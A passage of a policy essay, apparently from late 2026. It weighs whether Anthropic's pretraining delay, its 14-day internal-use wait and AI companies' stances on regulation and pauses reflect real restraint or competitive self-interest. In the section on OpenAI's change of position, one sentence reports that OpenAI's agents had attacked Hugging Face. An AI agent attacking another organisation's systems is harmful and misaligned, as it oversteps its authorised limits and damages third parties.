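In an essay on November 30, 2026, that also proposed legislation, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic would wait longer if its safety and security work hadn't progressed enough by then. This delay comes closest to the left-hand column of the table because no incident had prompted it. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls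 for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei also denied that there had been any credible concern about one.

News reports sometimes confused this with a different measure. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models. That pause will last until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects and blocks harmful requests. He added that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. He called these delays costly but gave no figure.

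Anthropic's six-week postponement probably reduces a lead of a few months by less than six weeks, because the company didn't stop its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods until January, and the run they start then should produce a better model than the November run would have. Lifland estimates that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect.

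His estimate is about danger, not revenue. Customers may still get the next model several weeks later than otherwise, and Anthropic may lose sales to a rival. But if he is even roughly right, Anthropic's position in the race to automate AI research has barely changed, and six weeks is a misleading measure of what it gave up.

After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Lifland thinks this could matter more than the six weeks, because the company would have to wait again with each new model. If Anthropic kept to the rule while AI gradually took over AI research, he expects the rule would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

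The wait affects Anthropic's use of AI to build better AI. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus that Anthropic published before selling shares, this is the company's core business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it can't do it. A developer bent on winning would be reluctant to give up even two weeks of that work.

But Anthropic can end the wait whenever it likes. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The wait also exempts work on alignment, security and safety once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use, and Anthropic decides which work qualifies. The rule would slow Anthropic down much only when new models were greatly speeding up research, which is when the company would have most reason to drop it.

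Moving staff may be the larger sacrifice. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. One hundred people is roughly 2 percent of the approximately 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September, but a much larger share of those who can improve a frontier model. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) writes that the earlier group will work on safety and security indefinitely. While they do, they aren't making the next model more capable, and rivals will probably notice whether they return to that work.

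Anthropic was already moving very fast when it made these changes. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported earlier in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. This is METR's estimate for well-specified tasks, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double the speed, a company could stop completely for six weeks out of every twelve and still progress as fast as it had the year before, and Anthropic stopped much less than that.

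### What outsiders can check

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training start, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. AI schedules often slip for ordinary reasons. In 2024 Amodei would say only that Claude Opus 3.5, a model planned for that year, would arrive "at some point", and The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* linked this to technical difficulties across the industry. If a company described a delay like that as restraint, outsiders wouldn't be able to tell that it wasn't.

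A reader called Archimedes suggests another possibility in the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and be ready to use its time and chips for the next stage of their training, which would make the pause part of a normal cycle. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replies that somebody inside the company would blow the whistle if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead. A whistleblower would probably expose an outright lie, but wouldn't expose a generous description of a schedule that was going to change anyway.

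The better reply is that Anthropic disclosed the delay in its prospectus, which it filed on October 26, five weeks before it had an essay to promote and more than three weeks before its shares began trading. NDTV reports that Anthropic told investors in the risk section that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model for more than a month to protect its model weights and intellectual property from theft. Anthropic also warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. American law makes a company liable for material misstatements in a prospectus, even unintentional ones. Tech Trenches concedes this point and accepts that Anthropic did delay something.

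The liability is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it mainly protects investors from companies that hide bad news. Exaggerating a delay would have made Anthropic look slower than it was, and an investor would struggle to show that she had lost money by believing it. Companies also fill prospectuses with warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's ran to about 94 pages. The filing is good evidence that the delay happened, but not that the company had the motives Amodei later gave.

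The two accounts differ slightly. The prospectus, as NDTV describes it, says the purpose was to prevent theft, while Amodei's essay also cites the model's alignment. Alignment may have become a reason later, or Anthropic's lawyers may have mentioned only the reason that investors would most readily accept. Alignment is the reason that would best distinguish a sincere developer from a selfish one, but it appears only in the essay, which has no legal force.

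Anthropic could easily settle some of this by letting METR's embedded evaluators look at the old training schedule and publish a sentence on whether the November date was real. The evaluators could also log which research projects used a new model during its 14-day wait. Competitors wouldn't learn how to build anything from either step.

### A delay announced by a newly listed company

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, eleven days before the announcement. Anthropic had raised $81 billion, the most any company had ever raised by going public. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company was worth $2 trillion at one point on its first day of trading and about $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

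Sceptics found the timing suspicious and noted that Anthropic had kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, and updated versions of its two most advanced models on November 9, ten days before the listing. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic postponed a training run nobody could see while releasing everything it could sell that quarter on time.

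The releases show that Anthropic protected its current revenue. They weaken Amodei's argument less than they seem to, because he called for slower growth in capability and didn't promise to stop releasing models. Postponing a training run reduces future danger more directly than holding back a modest update does. Anthropic has also delayed the general release of some newer models, so it has held back products that customers would miss.

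Tech Trenches also lists several years of warnings issued close to a product launch or a financing event, though its author admits he can't prove the timing was deliberate. The pattern is weak evidence because Anthropic launched products and raised money so often in 2026 that a warning issued at random would probably have fallen near one or the other.

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement. Nolan reported a gain of roughly 7 percent at the opening, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reported a close of $106.45, up 15.9 percent. The rise doesn't show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Investors who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, and Tech Trenches says that funds tracking an index run by the company MSCI had to buy the stock that day. Rumours had also spread over the weekend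 that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which it hasn't confirmed.

The price shows that a newly listed developer can announce a training delay without its shares collapsing. Anthropic's next delay will therefore be slightly weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about its investors would now be less afraid to announce one.

The prospectus also indicates that Anthropic has room to slow down. Mowshowitz reports that the company had raised $141 billion by the end of June and still held $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a few weeks without a new model wouldn't have threatened its survival. The founders collectively control a special share with 50.1 percent of the vote on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can sell but can't easily replace leaders who decide to slow down.

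However, Anthropic has signed cloud computing agreements worth about $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it noncancelable, according to the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes. That is between $45 billion and $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Almost half of that revenue came in the last three months, so Anthropic may well be able to pay, but only if it stays popular with customers. This puts real pressure on the company, much of which it created by signing the contracts.

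### Other reasons to wait

A company that only wanted to win would still have had good reasons to do much of what Anthropic did in November, such as protecting its next model from theft. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and was building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work. For security reasons alone, an insincere developer's chance of pausing might be much closer to 0.6 than to 0.3.

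Anthropic may have paused general releases partly to limit its liability, since a cautious lawyer could recommend the same delay as a worried safety researcher. If criminals used a new model because its misuse classifiers were poor, their victims might sue Anthropic, which now also has public shareholders who could sue.

Chip supply may have influenced the date of the training run. Anthropic expected SpaceXAI to finish delivering the computing power it had promised in December 2026, for about $3.1 billion a month. A run starting in January could use more chips than one starting in November. Anthropic hasn't given this as a reason, and it may intend those chips for customers. But if the new capacity made January a better time to start anyway, Anthropic gave up less by delaying.

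Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares were listed. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe lab. The company recruits partly on its reputation for responsibility, so it could gain a good deal by doing something visibly responsible. CyberScoop also reports that American voters had just shown their anger at AI companies in the midterm elections, and that the new Congress was due to meet in January.

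The delay may also have reduced Anthropic's lead less than it would have in the spring, because a competitor had slowed down. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that safety problems had already delayed OpenAI by about as much that autumn. He also suspects that Chinese developers were falling behind because American companies had made distillation harder.

This last reason doesn't count against the company as the others do. If Anthropic delayed partly because OpenAI had paused, it behaved like an assurance developer, since a dilemma or deadlock developer would have used those weeks to pull ahead. But Amodei hasn't said that OpenAI's pause was a reason, and the prospectus suggests the opposite about Anthropic's general policy. Mowshowitz reads it to mean that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of the pacing to be industry-wide.

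Mowshowitz has a mixed view of Amodei's claim to have given up revenue and parts of Anthropic's lead. In his response to the November essay, he writes that the company sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. The November measures probably include some of each. Protecting the weights was in Anthropic's interest, but it is harder to find a selfish reason for moving senior researchers off the next model indefinitely.

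If Anthropic's safeguards still fall short in January, its decision whether to extend the delay will be a better test of its motives than November was. By then the new chips should have arrived, the publicity will have faded, and OpenAI may be training at full speed again, so a developer that only wanted to win would find it much harder to keep waiting.

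## What developers ask for when a rule would bind every rival

Anthropic's decision in January will again be about whether to hold back alone. A law that slowed every competitor at once would remove the reason developers usually give for going fast. A developer that would rather race should resist such a law, but one that falls short only because of its rivals should want it, especially if Gan is right that even labs competing for a prize would be far better off under it.

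A company's support for a law can still mislead, because the law may burden its rivals more than it burdens the company. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or part of one, gets the government to regulate in its favour, and George Stigler argued in 1971 that most regulation works this way. A company also risks nothing by supporting a law that nobody expects to pass. A developer's position is therefore most informative when legislators are about to vote on a bill that would restrict the developer as much as its rivals.

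### Bills that could have passed

California came close to adopting a law of this kind in 2024. SB 1047 covered any company that did business in the state and spent more than $100 million training a very large model. The company would have had to test the model for catastrophic dangers, be able to shut it down, and keep it off the market if the risk was unreasonable. The legislature passed the bill in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

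OpenAI opposed the California bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that Congress should regulate frontier AI, not the states, and warned that the bill could drive engineers out of California. OpenAI was rejecting a rule that was likely to pass, while Congress was not close to passing a comparable one. Google and Meta opposed the bill too. Meta gave away its models' weights and feared liability for what others did with them.

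Anthropic asked for changes to the California bill, including one that would stop the state from suing a developer before any harm had occurred. After lawmakers narrowed the bill, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. This helped the bill but was not quite an endorsement. Musk said California should probably pass it, although it would also have bound xAI.

A company that opposed SB 1047 may have thought the bill was badly designed, so its opposition doesn't prove that it preferred to race. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. He argues that an early law might therefore have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks, and someone with no company to protect could have thought the same.

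OpenAI's record in Europe is harder to explain this way. In May 2023 Altman told the US Senate that the government should license powerful models. Eight days later he said in London that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon took this back. TIME then reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. The licensing idea was not in a bill, whereas the AI Act was on its way to becoming law.

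In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that developers could sign to show they were meeting the AI Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act, but it still has to obey the Act.

California tried again that year with a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to TechCrunch. OpenAI also wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European code or a safety agreement with the federal government.

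| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code (2025) | SB 53 (2025) | Overriding state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Signed | Lobbied against | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Signed | Endorsed | Opposed unless a strong federal law replaces them |
| Google | Opposed | Signed | Did not endorse | Lobbied for it |
| Meta | Opposed | Refused | Lobbied against | Lobbied for it |
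| xAI | Musk in favour | Signed the safety chapter only | Did not endorse | Sued Colorado over its AI law |

Anthropic does best in this comparison, but SB 53 would have changed little for it. It already published a safety framework and reports on its models, so the law mostly required its rivals to do the same. OpenAI's opposition is more telling, because it published similar documents and would also have had to change little, yet it still preferred not to have a Californian law.

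### Whether states may regulate at all

The last column of the table covers preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies argue that 50 sets of rules would be unworkable. That is a fair argument for one national rule, but some of the proposals would have removed the state rules without replacing them.

In the spring of 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta and others were pressing the Senate to agree. Amodei argued against the ban in The New York Times and asked for a federal transparency standard. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. OpenAI had proposed in March that companies be exempt from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government.

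The Trump administration has since tried to block state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge them in court. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court ruled. The original law mainly addressed discrimination by automated systems, so xAI's suit isn't good evidence of what Musk thinks about rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

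Anthropic kept its position while its rivals changed theirs. Sunil's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the company told Congress in June 2026 not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. By then Anthropic had also backed laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of all three states as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and none of them limits how fast companies can develop AI.

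### Who paid for what

Donations are better evidence than endorsements because donors spend money to influence whether a law passes. In August 2025 a political committee called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, promising to support candidates who favoured AI development and opposed a patchwork of state laws. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $25 million with his wife that year. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law.

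Meta set up its own committees, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI regulated.

Anthropic could easily afford the gift, since it raised $30 billion from investors in the same month. But the gift was still risky because it set the company against an administration that disliked regulation and bought software for the government. Brockman gave his own money rather than OpenAI's, so his donation shows what one powerful person at OpenAI wanted. Leading the Future also says it favours a single national framework, but a donor who mainly wanted that could have paid to promote a federal law without funding a campaign against the legislator who wrote a state one.

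### Proposals to slow everyone down

In 2026 the debate moved from transparency to speed. In July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter on the subject. They worked for competing companies, so they could hardly all have hoped to gain on one another. But the letter didn't bind their employers, and researchers can want something quite different from what directors will accept.

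Amodei used the letter's phrase in his September essay, which set out three steps. Companies would let in embedded evaluators, democratic governments would help companies agree on a pace, and the United States would seek an understanding with China. He said that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so developers might need permission to slow down together even if they all wanted to.

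He also wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Someone in a prisoner's dilemma would say this, but so would the head of a leading company who wanted to stop others from catching up.

By November he was proposing a law with five main elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
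- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Embedded evaluators would have roughly an employee's access at every frontier company.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before anyone used it to improve later models, and an agency could lengthen the wait.
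- An agency would set capability thresholds that companies couldn't pass without matching improvements in safety and security.

The proposal goes further than his June proposal, which would have let the government block the deployment of a model but included no waiting period. Diario TI notes that he still gives no values for the thresholds. Lifland, who would like a longer waiting period, estimates that if this one started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

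Anthropic will make itself wait 14 days, but it wants a law that makes everyone wait at least 60. The constraint explanation predicts this difference, because a company that fears its rivals should accept much more delay when they have to accept it too. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic were already bound by the longer wait rather than only asking for it.

### OpenAI's change of position

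On September 9, 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules, a request that Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated as a reversal. The rules would include incident reporting, independent assessment and tests that a model must pass before release. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these tests pre-deployment evaluation gates. OpenAI said it would keep supporting state legislation until Congress acted.

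OpenAI also endorsed four Californian bills. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* quotes the company as saying it had changed its mind about some of them because of "the recent jump in capabilities". This is reasonable, since a developer that thinks the danger has grown should become more willing to accept a rule. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

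But the bills wouldn't restrain OpenAI much. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), SB 813 sets up a way to approve independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire them. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. The third bill deals with children's use of companion chatbots, and the fourth requires companies that sell synthetic genes to screen for dangerous sequences. Newsom signed the first two on the day OpenAI announced its support, so the endorsement could hardly have affected whether they passed.

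OpenAI didn't name a federal bill either. It asked Congress to act before adjourning in December, which left about three months to pass a law, and nobody had yet drafted one that met its specification. A company takes little risk in asking for a law on those terms, because the law is unlikely to pass in time.

Altman and Brockman made a more ambitious proposal on November 30, a few hours after Amodei published his. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They want to measure progress partly by perplexity, the text-prediction score that OpenAI had begun to publish. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position for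 me to be excited about", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

OpenAI's reasoning closely fits the constraint explanation. The company says that it is making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, and that cautious labs need shared rules so they aren't left behind. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

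Those omissions matter because a common rule has to be enforceable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Amodei wants the law to decide, whereas OpenAI's essay relies on an agreement between labs and gives governments no specific role. It adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures because they depend on the company's internal code. Of the proposals, OpenAI's has the strictest limit but no regulator. OpenAI may see the agreement as an addition to a law, though, since it had asked for mandatory law in September.

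### Dissenters and signatories

Mark Zuckerberg disagreed that the industry needed to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported in September that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, implying that companies could make such decisions for themselves. If he is right that a developer can safely hold back alone, competition doesn't compel the others as much as they say.

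Meta may also hold its position because it is behind, which makes a common rule less attractive. If every company moves at half speed, one that is three months behind needs six months instead of three to reach the point where its rival is now. The leaders' enthusiasm for pacing and Meta's lack of it could therefore both be self-interested. xAI doesn't fit the pattern as neatly, since Musk responded to Amodei's September essay by posting "Dario is right" on X, although the post doesn't commit xAI to anything.

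Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI all signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The Associated Press reported that they agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord covers nearly all the main American competitors, but nobody can enforce it. A developer that would rather race than be bound by a common rule could sign it, receive praise and keep racing, so the signatures don't show which developers want such a rule. Amodei welcomed the accord, but argued in November that voluntary promises weren't enough because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public.

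Congress may not adopt Amodei's own proposals. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that they met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and President Trump has repeatedly argued against strict regulation. However, Democrats take over the House of Representatives in January, and developers already have a bill to support or oppose.

The bill is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Its original text would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan now wants it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who objected to a three-year ban on state rules in the proposed federal law because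 "three years is a lifetime in AI".

Amodei has said that a federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to go further. If the other developers want strong common rules, they should be able to accept Trahan's version. A company that supports the bill only if it blocks stricter state laws would show legislators that it cares more about uniform rules than about safety.

### Would they stop if everyone stopped?

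A pause that bound everyone would be the strictest common rule, and few leaders have said they would want one. Demis Hassabis came closest at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it, and he said he thought so. But he runs Google DeepMind, not Google, whose lobbyists had worked to stop states from regulating AI.

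Amodei, also at Davos, said that he would prefer a slower pace, but that the obstacle was foreign adversaries building the same technology. He suggested that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work something out. These remarks suggest that he would slow down if his rivals did.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month. The pause would have held back OpenAI, which had GPT-4, while xAI had no model, so his signature is poor evidence that he would accept a pause now.

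OpenAI's promise in November has a different condition. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Even a company that loved racing should prefer no superintelligence to one that humans can't control. The promise doesn't cover what OpenAI would choose if it thought it could keep control and its rivals offered to stop. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman had said in September that pacing doesn't mean stopping innovation.

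When Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", he gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the first concerns rivals, and it would no longer apply if China and everybody else had agreed to stop and inspectors could confirm that they had. The other two would be reasons to keep building AI even if nobody else did.

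Scott Alexander has asked leaders to separate these reasons by saying whether they would want a pause that bound everyone. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer, and to admit it if his other objections would lead him to reject even that pause. A leader who says yes is claiming that only competition keeps him from pausing. Since the pause would also bind his rivals, he can't cite competition as a reason to say no.

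Saying no to an indefinite pause wouldn't show a preference for winning, though, because a patient hoping for a cure could also say no without caring which company found it. Amodei's second reason is like the patient's, and his third is a belief about risk. A better test of whether he cares about being first would be to ask him about a pause of a fixed length, say two years, after which every company would resume from where it had stopped. He has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He would lose two years of AI's benefits, but his company would keep its position and could continue studying existing models during the pause.

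Some politicians want a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. A developer can oppose that bill for the same reasons Amodei gives against a pause, so opposing it would show that the developer wants to build superintelligence but not why.

### The charge of capture

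In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was damaging start-ups. Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. His proposals in November would also apply only to frontier companies. That limit addresses the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but it wouldn't address a complaint from Meta or xAI, which are large enough to be covered.

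HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes a different accusation, that the outside evaluators Amodei wants would come from a movement tied to Anthropic by money and personal relationships, so the company's friends would control its competitors. The article goes much too far when it says that Anthropic or its associates directly control all these institutions. METR, for example, criticised Anthropic's risk report in May. But many people who evaluate AI for catastrophic risks do know one another, and a rival could reasonably object to an evaluator with links to Anthropic. Congress could deal with much of this problem by having the government choose and pay the evaluators.

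In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls the capture story clearly false, partly because the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. Those early warnings mean the leaders very probably didn't invent the fear, but they don't show that the rules are fair, because a frightened person can still propose a rule that happens to suit him. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle noted that Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they were good for business. A company can support a safety rule for both kinds of reason.

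Parts of Amodei's proposal look more self-interested. He wants stricter controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back Chinese developers without restricting Anthropic. There may be excellent reasons for such controls, but his support for them isn't evidence of whether he would accept limits on his own company.

Other parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as regulatory capture. Established companies that want protection usually ask for one national law that shields them from lawsuits and stricter state laws. Amodei instead wants states to be able to go further. He also says that complying with the new law shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm caused by carelessness, even though Anthropic has as much to lose from lawsuits as any rival.

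Mowshowitz worries that companies could obey such a law without changing much. He doubts that anyone can specify a risk assessment that xAI or Meta couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which he thinks shows that it will prepare one version for the law and another "for real". If he is right, developers would give up very little by supporting such a law.

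### Whose lead a rule would take

A rule could take away the leading developer's lead, depending on how the rule works. Suppose one company reaches a dangerous level of capability now and its closest rival will reach it in three months.

| Rule | Leader can go on | Rival can go on | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Month 3 | 3 months |
| Each company waits three months | Month 3 | Month 6 | 3 months |
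| Each company must build its own safeguards, which takes the leader two months and the rival five | Month 2 | Month 8 | 6 months |
| Nobody goes on until month 6 | Month 6 | Month 6 | None |

Amodei's waiting period would leave the order of the companies roughly as it is. His thresholds could extend Anthropic's lead, because each company could continue once its own safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic has put more people on safety than most. The public should want careful companies to get ahead of careless ones, so this is no argument against the thresholds. But a company confident in its safety team could therefore support them and still be trying to win.

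A limit that applied to every developer until the science improved would be a sacrifice for the leader, since its rivals would catch up while it waited. OpenAI's proposal might work this way, because its limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. It might instead work like Amodei's thresholds, because OpenAI also says that a developer could continue by demonstrating its own safeguards. OpenAI hasn't said which it means, so it is unclear whether it has offered to give up its lead.

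Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would most restrict the companies with the most chips. Amodei prefers thresholds to caps. He may be right that thresholds target the danger better, but Anthropic has also committed to buying about $450 billion of cloud computing, so a cap would be particularly expensive for it.

Even rules that preserved Anthropic's lead would delay the revenue the company needs to pay for those contracts, and would let officials stop a training run it wanted to finish. A chief executive who thought only of his shareholders wouldn't ask for such rules unless he expected Congress to reject them.

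## What private records and departing staff show

Companies have reasons to please the customers, investors and regulators who read their announcements. Someone writing to a friend or in a diary has less reason to hide an unattractive motive. For example, an executive who asks for a law because he expects Congress to reject it won't say so in public, but he might tell a colleague. Lawsuits and resignations have made a lot of this private material public, most of it about OpenAI.

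### How private words mislead

People who disclose private records usually choose which ones. Suppose a founder who cares mainly about safety writes something greedy on one page in 100, and a founder who cares mainly about money does so on one page in ten. If an observer who considers either founder equally likely opens a page at random and finds greed, the chance that its writer cares mainly about money rises to 91 percent. But a hostile lawyer who reads 1,000 pages will find about ten greedy ones from the first founder and 100 from the second, and he needs only one to show a jury. The jury can learn almost nothing from that page unless they also know what was on the others.

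Founders also write to persuade each other. When Altman told Musk in 2015 that someone other than Google should build AI first, he was seeking support from a man who already feared Google. The email is good evidence of what Altman thought would persuade Musk, but weaker evidence of what Altman himself believed. A diary has no reader to persuade, though people sometimes use diaries to try out ideas they later drop.

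### Brockman's journal

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. His lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal, which OpenAI accepts is real, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2017 the founders were discussing a for-profit company, which Musk wanted to control. Fortune (2026) quotes an entry from that September in which Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

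That November, Brockman and Altman assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman then wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to this if they changed course three months later. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) dates Brockman's question about money to a few days after an assurance to Musk, which makes it look as if Brockman had deceived him to get rich. Fortune, using a date from a judge's order, places the question about two months before the November meeting, when Brockman was still weighing Musk's terms.

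At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer asked Brockman why he hadn't given most of his stake to OpenAI's nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that the stake was worth almost $30 billion. OpenAI published a rebuttal of some of Musk's claims about the journal, but Tom's Hardware notes that the rebuttal didn't address the passage about money. In the same passage, Brockman wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would choose.

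The journal shows that Brockman wanted to be rich and privately doubted a promise soon after making it. It doesn't show how he ranked safety against speed, because he was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, not whether to release a model. His later donation to a committee that opposes state AI laws is better evidence on that question.

### Control and capital

Emails from the same negotiation, which the lawsuit made public, are mostly about who would be in charge. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, even though OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AGI dictatorship. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive, and whether AGI was really his main motivation. They probably meant what they wrote, since they were risking a quarrel with their main donor, but they too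 had an interest in who won.

The founders were still accusing each other nine years later. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it and pass that control to his children. Musk presented himself as the defender of its original safety mission. Both men had an obvious reason to make these claims in court, but the emails show that suspicions about a desire for control already existed in 2017.

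OpenAI's lawyers argued that the company had never made a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, and that it needed a commercial structure to raise enough money, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. One of Musk's own emails supports the second point. In December 2018, after leaving the board, he wrote that OpenAI would need billions of dollars a year to matter beside Google, and put its chances without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%." He had no reason then to help OpenAI defend itself against him, so the email is good evidence that people close to OpenAI really thought it was short of capital when it set up its commercial subsidiary in 2019. But OpenAI needed billions only because it wanted to keep up with Google.

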